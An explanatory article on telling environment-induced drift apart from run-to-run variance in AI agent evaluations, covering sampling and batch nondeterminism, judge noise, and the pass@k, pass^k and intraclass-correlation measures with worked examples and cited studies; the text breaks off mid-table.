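# Separating environment-induced drift from run-to-run variance in AI agents

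## Run-to-run variance and drift in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in several steps, calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next step. Run-to-run variance is the spread in outcomes when the same agent repeats the same task and nothing has been changed. Drift is a lasting change in the agent's behaviour that occurs because someone has altered the model, the software around it or a service it depends on. Either can make a task fail today that passed yesterday, but an engineer needs to do more runs if the cause is variance and repair something if it is drift.

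The term "drift" is not used consistently. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) uses "baseline behavioural drift" for the variability between responses to repeated identical prompts, which is run-to-run variance. In the stricter sense, drift is a lasting change in the distribution of an agent's behaviour, so a single unusual run does not count as drift.

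### Agent, harness, environment and run

A language model on its own only turns text into text. The harness is the software that makes it an agent: the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), tool definitions, memory handling, rules for retrying failed calls, and default settings. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" therefore means evaluating the model and the harness together. It uses "evaluation harness" for different software, which hands out the test tasks and grades the results.

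The environment is everything outside the model and harness that the agent reads or acts on, such as tools, external services, web pages, files and data. For an agent that books flights, it includes the flight-search service and the airline's reservation system. In a test, part of the environment may be a virtual machine or a Docker container (a sealed package of software). Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* describes how much work these take to build and maintain.

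A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by the agent at one task, which a grader then marks as a pass or a fail. In an example from Anthropic's engineers, a booking agent may end by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

### How behaviour changes while the weights stay frozen

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. A developer can freeze them, so that an agent uses the same file in March and April, but they only partly determine what happens in a run. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of reusable agent procedures, describe "environmental drift", in which an unedited procedure stops working because a tool, interface or data format has changed. Service owners release new versions, retire endpoints (the addresses other software uses to reach a service), alter schemas (the prescribed fields of a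 request or reply) and add tools. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) lists these changes and raises the untested possibility that the agent's own memory still holds the old interface. A task can also change over time. For example, "Book the cheapest direct flight on 12 March" becomes a different problem once that flight has sold out.

The loss of accuracy from drift can be modest. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 300 tool-calling examples before and after they altered the interface text the model reads. With all the alterations together, accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.3%. Most of the drop came from adding a distractor, a tool whose description overlapped with that of the right one, which lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on its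 own. Renaming and reordering parameters lowered it by 0.7 points, and stale or promotional wording in the descriptions by 1.3. On another set of 200 examples, GPT-4o-mini, a stronger closed model, fell less, from 86.5% to 84.0%. The researchers designed the alterations themselves, but found counterparts among them for nine of the eleven changelog entries they checked from the software companies Notion and Stripe.

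Tool descriptions of this kind are part of the harness if the agent's operator keeps them in its own files, and part of the environment if the tool's provider supplies them at each run.

This matters wherever someone approves or audits an agent as a fixed version, because the agent's behaviour can change after approval while its version number stays the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this problem for medical devices in its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), a call for evidence with no regulatory force. The FDA said that the static benchmarks now in use are not designed to predict behaviour in changing settings. Rao, Keller and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST drew on three workshops and 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), which lists detecting drift and setting performance baselines among the unsolved problems.

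### A booking agent with 50 daily tasks

Suppose an operator tests a booking agent once a day on each of 50 fixed tasks. The agent's true pass rate is 80%, meaning that 80% of runs would succeed if the operator could repeat every task endlessly under unchanged conditions. Then the flight-search service, which used to return the fare as a single number, starts splitting it into base fare and taxes. In some runs the agent compares only base fares and books the wrong flight. In others it adds the parts correctly, where a conventional program might have crashed, so the true pass rate falls to 70% rather than to zero. This is environment-induced drift because the service changed while the agent's weights and harness stayed the same.

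The ten-point loss is an assumption. It is twice the loss that Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured, and they changed what the model reads before it calls a tool, whereas the booking agent has trouble with what the tool returns. A real format change could cause a larger or smaller loss.

Each day's score is an estimate of the true pass rate, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two. Treat every run as an independent toss of a coin that lands on "pass" with probability p = 0.8. For n = 50 runs the standard error is

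√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. On about 95 days in 100 the operator will see a score somewhere from 70% to 90% while nothing at all has changed. After the change of format the standard error is 6.5 points, and on about 8 days in 100 the agent will still score 80% or better. A fall of ten points can thus go unnoticed on any single day, and an ordinary bad day can look exactly like it.

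Measurements on real agents show a spread of the same order. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. An agent's score from one run per task had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice from a model's output. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so a similar agent run once on each of 50 similar tasks would have a standard deviation of at least 4.7 points.

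### False alarms and missed changes

To interpret a low score, the operator starts from the null hypothesis that nothing has changed and the true pass rate is still 80%, then calculates how often the agent would score that low or lower. Suppose the operator raises an alarm whenever the agent passes 34 tasks or fewer. With an unchanged agent, this happens on 3.1% of days, and each time it is a false alarm. With a true pass rate of 70%, it happens on 43% of days. That 43% is the rule's power, the probability that it detects a change of this size. On the other 57% of days, the operator misses the change.

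Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. If the operator raises an alarm only at 31 passes or fewer, false alarms fall to about one day in 400, but the power drops to 14%. If the operator applies the milder rule every day, an unchanged agent has a 61% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in 30 days. More runs reduce both types of error, and the number a comparison needs depends on the size of the change.

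Anthropic recommends 20 to 50 simple tasks for a first test suite because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Mature agents typically show smaller effects, which may require more tasks to detect. Anthropic also advises that tests meant to catch regressions should have a pass rate close to 100%. At a true pass rate of 98%, the standard error on 50 tasks is only 2.0 points, so a ten-point fall would be much easier to detect than the same fall from 80%.

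A confidence interval gives a range of true pass rates that fit the observed score. If the agent passes 35 of 50 tasks, the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 81% (by Wilson's formula, a standard choice for small samples). The "95%" means that about 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true rate. This interval includes both 70% and 80%, so the day's data are not enough to tell whether anything has changed. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", to pass and fail for such cases. That seems right, because a dashboard that can only show green or red will present many inconclusive days as findings.

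### What goes into the outcome of a run

The coin-toss calculation assumes that all tasks are equally hard and that the runs of one day have nothing in common. A simple additive model drops both assumptions. For task i on day t,

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + bₜ + δSₜ + eᵢₜ

Y is 1 if the run passes and 0 if it fails. The task's difficulty is represented by a, the share of runs that pass on an ordinary day before any change. This might be 0.95 for a simple direct flight and 0.5 for a trip through three cities with a baggage limit. The day effect, b, captures conditions shared by all runs on one day, such as heavy server load or a slow external service, and averages zero over many days. S is 0 before the change and 1 from the change onwards, and δ is the size of the lasting shift, which is −0.10 for the booking agent. The remaining term, e, is the random variation between individual runs.

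For a task with a = 0.9, run on a slow day (b = −0.05) after the format change, the chance of success is 0.9 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.75. The leftover is +0.25 if the run passes and −0.75 if it fails.

The model is a simplification, since probabilities cannot go above 1 and a change seldom affects all tasks equally. An average loss of ten points may mean that every task has become a little less reliable, or that five tasks that always passed now always fail. Anyone who reads the results task by task would spot the second case within days.

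Drift is the δ term, and the day effect is ordinary fluctuation, even when it is large. One day's scores can't distinguish the two, because both shift the whole suite in the same direction. The operator has to look at later days to see whether the shift goes away. How long it must last to count as drift is partly a convention. If a flight-search service runs slowly for two weeks and then recovers, the slowdown could count as either, so the operator should choose the period in advance.

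Differences in task difficulty cause the least trouble. The same 50 tasks run every day, so these differences add nothing to the day-to-day variation in the score. If 40 tasks always passed and 10 always failed, the score would be exactly 80% each day. The standard deviation of 5.7 points is the largest that independent runs can produce at an average pass rate of 80%.

Day effects, by contrast, increase the spread of daily scores. If they have a standard deviation of 3 points, the spread rises from 5.7 to about 6.4 points, which hardly matters. But if the operator runs every task ten times a day, for 500 runs in all, the coin-toss formula gives a standard error of 1.8 points, while the true figure is about 3.5 because all 500 runs share the same day effect. More runs on the same day average out the randomness of individual runs, but reducing the day effect requires running on more days.

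There is good reason to expect AI agents' test results to vary from day to day, but there are few measurements of how much. Anthropic warns that trials are not independent when they fail because of a shared limit, such as too little memory on the test machine. Its *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* also reports, as anecdote, that pass rates seem to vary with the time of day. Analysts in other fields, such as defence testing, routinely account for day-to-day variation. *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation*, published by Mobility Engineering Tech, explains that they use models with a random term for each day so that their conclusions hold beyond the few days tested. AI evaluators have been slower to adopt such methods. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that evaluation data are nested, with repetitions inside items and items inside domains, and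 that current statistical practice often overlooks this.

### Whether, when and why

An operator who suspects drift has three questions to answer, and each needs different evidence. The first is whether behaviour changed, that is, whether δ differs from zero. If the operator knows the date of a possible cause, for example because the flight-search company announced its new format, they can compare the runs before that date with the runs after it.

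Often nobody announces the change, so the operator must also estimate when S went from 0 to 1. This search can produce a false detection, because anyone who tries every possible date will find one that splits the scores into a better and a worse stretch, even in pure noise.

An operator cannot tell from pass rates alone why the agent's behaviour changed. The booking agent's scores would look the same if its developer had shortened the system prompt that week, or if the model's provider had quietly replaced the model under the same name. A date that matches a changelog entry is a clue, but several things may have changed in the same week. To separate these possible causes, the operator needs control arms, which are parallel sets of runs in which one possible cause stays fixed. Existing benchmarks offer little help. According to *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (2026), they frequently fail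 to separate the model's mistakes from tool failures and seldom track how tools change over time.

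## Why identical runs give different results

If the booking agent passes a task on Monday and fails it on Tuesday with nothing changed, the cause may be the model's random choice of words, the arithmetic of the server running it, or the services and graders around the agent. Operators often try to eliminate the variation by setting the temperature to 0 or fixing a random seed. That removes the deliberate randomness, but in the measurements published so far, scores vary about as much as before.

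### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each position it calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing among only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.5 they are 87%, 12% and just under 2%. As T approaches 0, the top token's probability approaches 100%, so software implements "temperature 0" by always taking the highest-scoring token.

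At any temperature above zero, the software draws a random number to pick each token. Small chances of a different pick add up over a long text. If the top token has a probability of 99% at each of 100 positions, two runs will agree on all 100 only about 14% of the time, and an agent's run is usually far longer than 100 tokens.

An engineer can start the random number generator from a fixed seed so that it produces the same draws every time. But the chosen token depends on the probabilities as well as the draw. If the top token has a probability of 0.66524 in one run and 0.66519 in the next, a draw of 0.66520 selects it in the first run and a different token in the second. *CoRun* (2026), a proposal for deterministic model serving, notes that the same prompt can produce different text even when users fix the seed and the sampling settings.

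### Rounding errors and other users' traffic

The probabilities can differ even when the prompt and the weights are the same, because computers round the numbers they add. They store each number with a limited count of digits, and the order of addition affects which digits they lose. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of a format that keeps three digits, where 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In the lab's test, adding the same eight numbers in shuffled orders gave 102 different totals. A model does a huge number of these additions for every token, so a different order shifts the scores slightly.

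A GPU, the type of processor that runs these models, divides work among many cores that finish at unpredictable times. The calculations in text generation do not normally depend on which core finishes first, and when the engineers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the result was the same to the last bit. They therefore think the unpredictable timing does not explain the changing order in text generation, although it is the usual explanation.

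They attribute the differences to batch size instead. A server processes several users' requests together, as a batch, because this uses the GPU more efficiently. Each core can compute a whole sum by itself when the batch is large, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which rounds differently. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server. The server would return identical answers if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no user controls what everyone else sends.

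LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which describes a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang, also identifies varying batch size as the largest source of nondeterminism. According to *Vosti* (2026), the output can also change when a server cuts a long prompt into chunks, reuses or recomputes stored intermediate results, or checks several guessed tokens at once. Fixing the arithmetic is therefore not enough if the scheduling software splits the input differently between runs. An agent is more exposed to these effects than a chatbot answering one question because it sends a new request at every step, and each request may land in a different batch.

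To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature 0, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The engineers then replaced the standard kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU) with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 responses were identical.

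This is good evidence for the batch-size explanation. It is weaker evidence about pass rates, because the test used a single prompt and nobody graded the answers. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, so a grader would have passed either.

### What deterministic serving costs

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't always use the fastest method for each batch. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 seconds on a first deterministic version and 42 seconds after the engineers improved one kernel. The engineers had not tried hard to optimise the deterministic version.

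Two 2026 papers suggest that deterministic inference still slows servers substantially. In *CoRun*'s measurements, batch-invariant kernels reduced the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* adds that if one request in a batch on a shared server needs determinism, every request in that batch has to go through the slow kernels. In its test, adding one such request cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why people now use deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification and rarely for serving customers.

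Other methods may add less overhead. *CoRun* keeps most of the standard kernels and pads batches to a fixed shape, which works because most of these kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of that shape. For now, an operator who reaches a model through a commercial interface should assume that it is not served deterministically unless the provider says otherwise. An operator who runs 50 tests a day on their own machines can probably accept tests that take twice as long.

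### How a one-token difference grows

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so two runs that differ in one token no longer have the same input. In an agent, the runs can diverge further because a differently worded thought may lead to a different tool call, which returns different information. Bjarnason and colleagues have measured this in the most detail so far.

Their 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified used three open-weight models. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with extra training for coding agents, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. They combined each model with two harnesses, which they call scaffolds: nano-agent, their own minimal one, and R2E-Gym, which has more features and which DeepSWE-preview's developers used in training. They ran each combination at the temperature the model's developers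 recommend (0.6 for Qwen3-32B, 1.0 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.2 for Devstral-2) and again at temperature 0. They ran each of these twelve configurations on the whole benchmark ten times. The trajectories, or complete records of each run, contain 1.88 million tool calls.

The best and worst of each configuration's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B with R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. If one developer published only the best run and another only the worst, the first would seem to have a much better agent, even though the agents were the same. The table gives each configuration's mean score and, in brackets, the standard deviation in percentage points.

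| Model | Harness | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% (0.7) | 16.4% (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% (1.4) | 22.3% (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% (1.0) | 20.4% (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% (1.5) | 19.2% (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% (1.1) | 63.8% (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% (1.5) | 35.4% (1.7) |

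Temperature 0 did not reduce the spread in any of the six pairs, and in four of them the spread was larger. The increases could be due to chance, because with ten runs per figure, one standard deviation would have to be about twice the other to stand out, and none is. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that temperature 0 makes an agent's score repeatable.

Setting the temperature to 0 also changed how well the agent performed. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other, while Devstral-2's score barely changed. If an operator tests at temperature 0 but serves customers at temperature 1, the tests may be measuring a noticeably worse agent than the one customers use, with no gain in precision.

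Greedy token choice probably helps so little because runs still diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median point at which two runs of the same task first diverged was the 5th token after the shared prompt at temperature 1.0 and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the median moved from the 9th token to the 32nd. Temperature 0 therefore delays the split, but the typical split still falls within the first 1% of the trajectory, before almost all the decisions that determine success.

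In one of their examples, Qwen3-32B had to change Paginator, a component of the web framework Django that splits long lists into pages, so that a program could loop over it directly. Two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At the 94th, one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run then searched a single file whose location it had assumed, inserted the new method in the wrong place and broke the program's syntax. The second searched the whole directory, examined more of the code and solved the task.

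The researchers picked this pair because it illustrates their point, and one pair can't prove that the wording caused the failure. Another run that began with "Let me search" might well have succeeded. The 60,000 trajectories are better evidence that early splits are normal and that scores vary, but they cover only programming tasks and open-weight models. Also, neither harness shortened or summarised the conversation as it grew. Many commercial agents do, and a summary that leaves out a different detail each time could plausibly add variation.

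### Timeouts, rate limits and expiring links

Even a perfectly repeatable model would give different results if its tools behaved differently from run to run. A flight search may time out, or a website may load too slowly for the agent to see the booking button. A service with a rate limit (a cap on requests per minute) may reject a call that would have gone through ten seconds later.

Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?*, list timeouts, slow pages, intermittent server errors and model nondeterminism among the causes of variation in web agents. They ran a plain GPT-5.4-mini agent three times on the same 187 tasks in a test copy of an online shop. Its average score was 38.5%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, or fewer than two tasks. Yet it solved 87 tasks at least once and only 52 all three times. The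 other 35 changed outcome between runs, but these changes largely cancelled out in the total score.

The researchers did not measure how much of this came from the websites and how much from the model. They also re-ran tasks when they noticed a network fault or a browser crash, so their figures leave out some of the noise that an unattended daily test would pick up.

When an agent learns from earlier tasks, a chance failure in one task can also affect later ones. If a page fails to load during task 10, the agent may store a different lesson, or none, and start every later task with that altered memory. Repeating task 10 afterwards does not correct the later results. The coin-toss formula for the standard error no longer applies because the runs are no longer independent. An operator who wants independent runs should reset the agent's memory before each one, unless the memory is what they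 are testing.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) instead held the environment fixed in *CONTRACTBENCH*. Its 33 tasks require an agent to use items such as download links and login tokens before they expire and to pass them on unchanged. A simulated clock replaces real time, a seed fixes every random element of the environment, and programs grade the results. With the models at temperature 0, all repeated runs had the same outcome in 86.6% of 733 model-task pairs.

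That is high agreement, but some of it is easy to achieve, because a model that cannot do a task will fail it every time, and several models in the benchmark passed few tasks or none. The remaining 13.4% may be more informative. The clock and the graders were deterministic, so these differences must have started with the models. Tight time limits then turned small differences in behaviour into passes and failures. For example, a link may expire before an agent uses it if the agent takes one more step than it did last time.

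Wang and colleagues attribute most of the variation to eight tasks, many of them sensitive to timing, and call the other 25 essentially deterministic. However, they list only 43 cases in which a model's runs disagreed on one of these eight tasks, out of about 98 across all tasks (13.4% of 733 pairs). If both figures cover the same models, the eight tasks account for a little under half of the variation. They are still clearly the least stable, since runs disagreed for an average of more than five models per task, compared with about two for the rest. For an operator with a fixed suite, a failure on a task that has passed every day for two months therefore deserves more attention than one on a task that fails every third day.

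Some of these sources affect more than one term of the additive model. Rounding differences have no obvious tendency to help or hurt the agent, so they should mostly add to e, the variation between individual runs. Timeouts and rate limits only hurt the agent, and they can affect all 50 tasks at once, so they also contribute to b, the day effect.

### Simulated users and model judges

Some tests require the agent to talk to a person, and developers usually use a second language model to simulate that person. When a program cannot check the outcome, a third model often grades it. These models have the same sampling and rounding effects as the agent, so a score can change even when the agent does exactly the same thing.

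Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the judge's noise from other variance in *MM-ToolSandBox*, an Apple test with 258 scenarios in which agents work with images and tools. They first ran the whole test three times, with a fresh agent, simulated user and environment each time. The success rate had a standard deviation of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. They then had the judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, grade one set of trajectories three times. Regrading alone gave standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 points.

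The judge's share looks surprisingly large. Full repetitions include a fresh judgement each time, so their variance should be the sum of the agent's variance and the judge's. For GPT-5.4, the total variance is 1.21² = 1.46 and the judge's is 0.95² = 0.90, or about 60% of the total. For Kimi, however, the judge alone varied more than the full process that includes it, which cannot be true of the underlying values. Three repetitions are too few to give reliable estimates, since a standard deviation calculated from three runs is compatible with a true value from about half to six times as large. The experiment does show that a judge's noise can be of the same order as the agent's, so it is not safe to ignore.

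Changing the judge affects scores much more than noise from a single judge does. When Ma and colleagues had two other models grade the same trajectories, the scores of all ten agents went up. Claude 4.5 Opus rose from 48.8% to 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash as judge and to 58.5% with a large Qwen model. The biggest increase, for Qwen 3.5-27B, was 12.4 points. The ranking of the agents hardly changed, so the choice of judge matters less for comparing models than for tracking one agent's score over time. If an operator replaces the judge partway through tracking, the change could produce, or hide, a shift as large as the booking agent's ten-point fall.

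Simulated users can fail too, for instance by leaving out a detail the agent needs. A human annotator checked 100 conversations and found that the simulated user had misbehaved in ten. Ma and colleagues used a model to flag such failures, but it caught only four of the ten and wrongly flagged 17 of the 90 good conversations. When they removed every scenario it had flagged, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 41.5% to 45.8%, while Kimi's stayed at about 41%. They did not measure how much of the run-to-run spread comes from the simulated user alone.

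The booking agent avoids most of this because its tasks state everything in the first message and a program can check the reservation database. Such a check removes one source of noise with almost no extra work. Where it isn't possible, operators should at least keep the judge's version and instructions fixed and save the trajectories, so they can grade old and new runs with the same judge.

### What determinism would and would not achieve

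Suppose the operator moves the booking agent to their own hardware and uses only deterministic serving software. The same input then produces the same tokens every time, which is very useful for debugging. An engineer can replay a failed run and watch it fail the same way, or change one line of the prompt and know that any difference in the output comes from that line. If the engineer also feeds the agent recorded tool replies, whole runs become repeatable.

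Thinking Machines Lab warns that even with deterministic kernels, a different GPU or a new software version may round differently, so an upgrade can change the results even though each version is consistent with itself. Customers of a commercial model provider cannot install deterministic kernels on its servers or stop it from changing the model.

More fundamentally, making an agent deterministic does not make it less sensitive to small changes in its input. A live flight search returns different fares each morning, and its replies may contain a timestamp or a session number. Any of these differences could make a run diverge, much as rounding did in the Paginator case. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which models' scores shifted substantially after meaning-preserving changes to spacing, punctuation or the order of examples.

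A deterministic score can therefore look more precise than it is. If the inputs never changed, the booking agent might pass the same 41 of 50 tasks every day, but that score would still be the result of one particular set of paths. If someone then updated the date in the system prompt, the agent might pass 37 or 43, even if its general ability to book flights had not changed. An operator who thought the repeated 41s showed a tiny margin of error would mistake the new score for drift.

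Repeating a deterministic run ten times produces the same result each time. To find out how reliable such an agent is, the operator has to introduce variation deliberately, by changing the seed (at a temperature above 0) or some harmless detail of the input between runs.

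## Measuring consistency with repeated trials

If an agent passes 40 of 50 tasks when each is run once, it may pass the same 40 every time, or it may have an 80% chance of passing each task. The operator has to run each task several times to tell which.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Let pᵢ be the probability that the agent passes task i in one run. The three usual measures are averages over all tasks:

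pass@1 = average of pᵢ

pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

pass^k = average of pᵢᵏ

pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs passes, so it rises as k grows. pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the probability that all k runs pass, so it falls. For k = 1 they are the same number, and some papers write pass^1 for pass@1.

pass@k makes sense for a programmer who can generate ten solutions and keep one that passes the unit tests. It is less useful to an airline, whose customers need the booking to be right the first time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, proposed pass^k for work of this kind. Their benchmark has customer-service agents deal with simulated customers, then checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

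Two agents can have the same pass@1 of 60% but differ in consistency. If the first has a 60% chance of passing each task on any trial, its pass^4 is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. If the second passes the same 60% of tasks on every trial and always fails the rest, its pass^4 is 0.60. The first agent scores higher on pass@4, with 0.97 compared with 0.60. A business that wanted to leave an agent unattended would probably prefer the second, because a human could handle the tasks it always fails.

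### Estimating the measures from n runs

Nobody knows pᵢ, so an evaluator has to estimate it. Suppose the agent runs a task n times and passes c times. Writing C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, Yao and colleagues estimate the task's contribution as

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and then average over tasks. Say the booking agent attempts a task five times and passes on runs 1, 2 and 4. Five runs make ten pairs. In three of them (1 and 2, 1 and 4, 2 and 4) both runs pass, so the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10 = 0.30. In one pair (3 and 5) both runs fail, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.90.

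Counting pairs of different runs gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that it would average out to the true value over many repetitions. Raising the observed pass rate to the power k is simpler, and here gives (3/5)² = 0.36, but the result is too high on average because it also counts pairs in which a run is matched with itself.

The bias can be large when k is high. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduces Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business-workflow tasks, each run 20 times, and uses the simpler method. It reports a pass^20 of 11.75% for GPT-5.2, although the agent passed all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The unbiased estimate is that same 8.7%, since there is only one way to choose 20 runs out of 20. The difference comes from tasks the agent nearly always passed. A task with 19 passes counts as 0.95²⁰ = 0.36 of a success under the simpler method and as zero under the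 unbiased one.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In Yao and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o had a pass^1 of about 61% on 115 retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Most of that 25% must have come from tasks the agent almost always passed. Raising a suite's average pass rate to the power k therefore underestimates pass^k whenever tasks differ in difficulty.

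Newer agents still complete far more tasks at least once than they complete every time. On Thinkingbox, Kimi K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.9%, but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by pass@1, at 58.3%, but second by pass^20, at 46.9%, so an operator's choice of agent could depend on the measure used.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop-computer tasks. An agent built on GPT-5 had a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 13 agents three times each on 97 industrial data-analysis tasks. Pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. These figures aren't comparable across benchmarks because the tasks and the values of k differ.

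A better model may mostly improve consistency. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports on agents that diagnose the causes of system failures, with three attempts at each case. Replacing Luna with Sol, a stronger model, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 percentage points, but it reduced the share solved in some attempts and not others from 32–36% to 7–8%. With Luna, one agent's three scores were 62%, 69% and 76%, a spread wide enough to reverse many comparisons based on a single attempt.

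### The link between pass^2 and run-to-run variance

A run scores 1 or 0, so its variance on task i is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals pᵢ − pᵢ². The average of pᵢ over all tasks is pass^1 and the average of pᵢ² is pass^2. This gives

average within-task variance = pass^1 − pass^2.

The variance that comes from differences between tasks is the average of pᵢ² minus the square of the average pᵢ:

between-task variance = pass^2 − (pass^1)².

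The two add up to pass^1 × (1 − pass^1), the total variance of one run on a randomly chosen task. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of this total that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = (pass^2 − (pass^1)²) / (pass^1 × (1 − pass^1)).

Both agents have a 60% pass rate. The erratic agent has a pass^2 of 0.36, a within-task variance of 0.24, and an ICC of 0. The steady agent has a pass^2 of 0.60, a within-task variance of 0, and an ICC of 1.

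When an operator repeats a fixed suite, only within-task variance adds random noise to the score. If the booking agent has a pass^1 of 0.80 and a pass^2 of 0.75, its within-task variance is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05. The standard error of one day's score is then √(0.05/50), or 3.2 points, compared with 5.7 points if all tasks were equally hard.

With three runs per task, the estimate of within-task variance is one third of the share of tasks with mixed results. In the online-shop test by Hajimiri and colleagues, 35 of 187 tasks had mixed results, so the estimated variance is 0.062. With a pass rate of 38.5%, the ICC is about 0.74. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, changing from Luna to Sol reduced within-task variance from about 0.11 to 0.025.

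The average doesn't show which tasks are unstable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports results from running Sonnet five times on each of 87 tasks. The scores, which allowed partial credit, had a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, for an ICC of 0.78. The median task had a standard deviation of only 0.007, but the quarter of tasks that did vary had a standard deviation of 0.350. Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them all five times. It would help an operator to keep a list of such unstable tasks.

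With few tasks and few runs, variance estimates can take impossible values. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a small test with two runs per configuration, reports a pass@1 of 87.5% and a pass^2 of 75.0% for agents that search for and book flights. These figures imply a within-task variance of 0.125 but a total variance of only 0.109, so the estimated variance between tasks is negative.

Some papers also confuse the two kinds of variance. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) defines a "variance amplification factor", which compares the variance of pass rates across long tasks with that across short ones. The paper describes this factor as showing whether longer tasks increase run-to-run variability. But an agent that always passed half the long tasks and always failed the rest could get a high value with no run-to-run variability.

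### Intraclass correlations on GAIA and FRAMES

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) studied the ICC in agents in the most detail, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a three-level test for general assistants, and 50 questions from FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. In the main experiments, they ran every question 64 times. They counted timeouts as failures and had OpenAI's o4-mini judge the answers.

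The table shows their results for two models with web search. The last column follows from the ICC and the between-question variance they published.

| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-question variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.08 |
| GAIA Level 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.05 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.06 |
| GAIA Level 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.06 |
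| GAIA Level 3 | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.04 |
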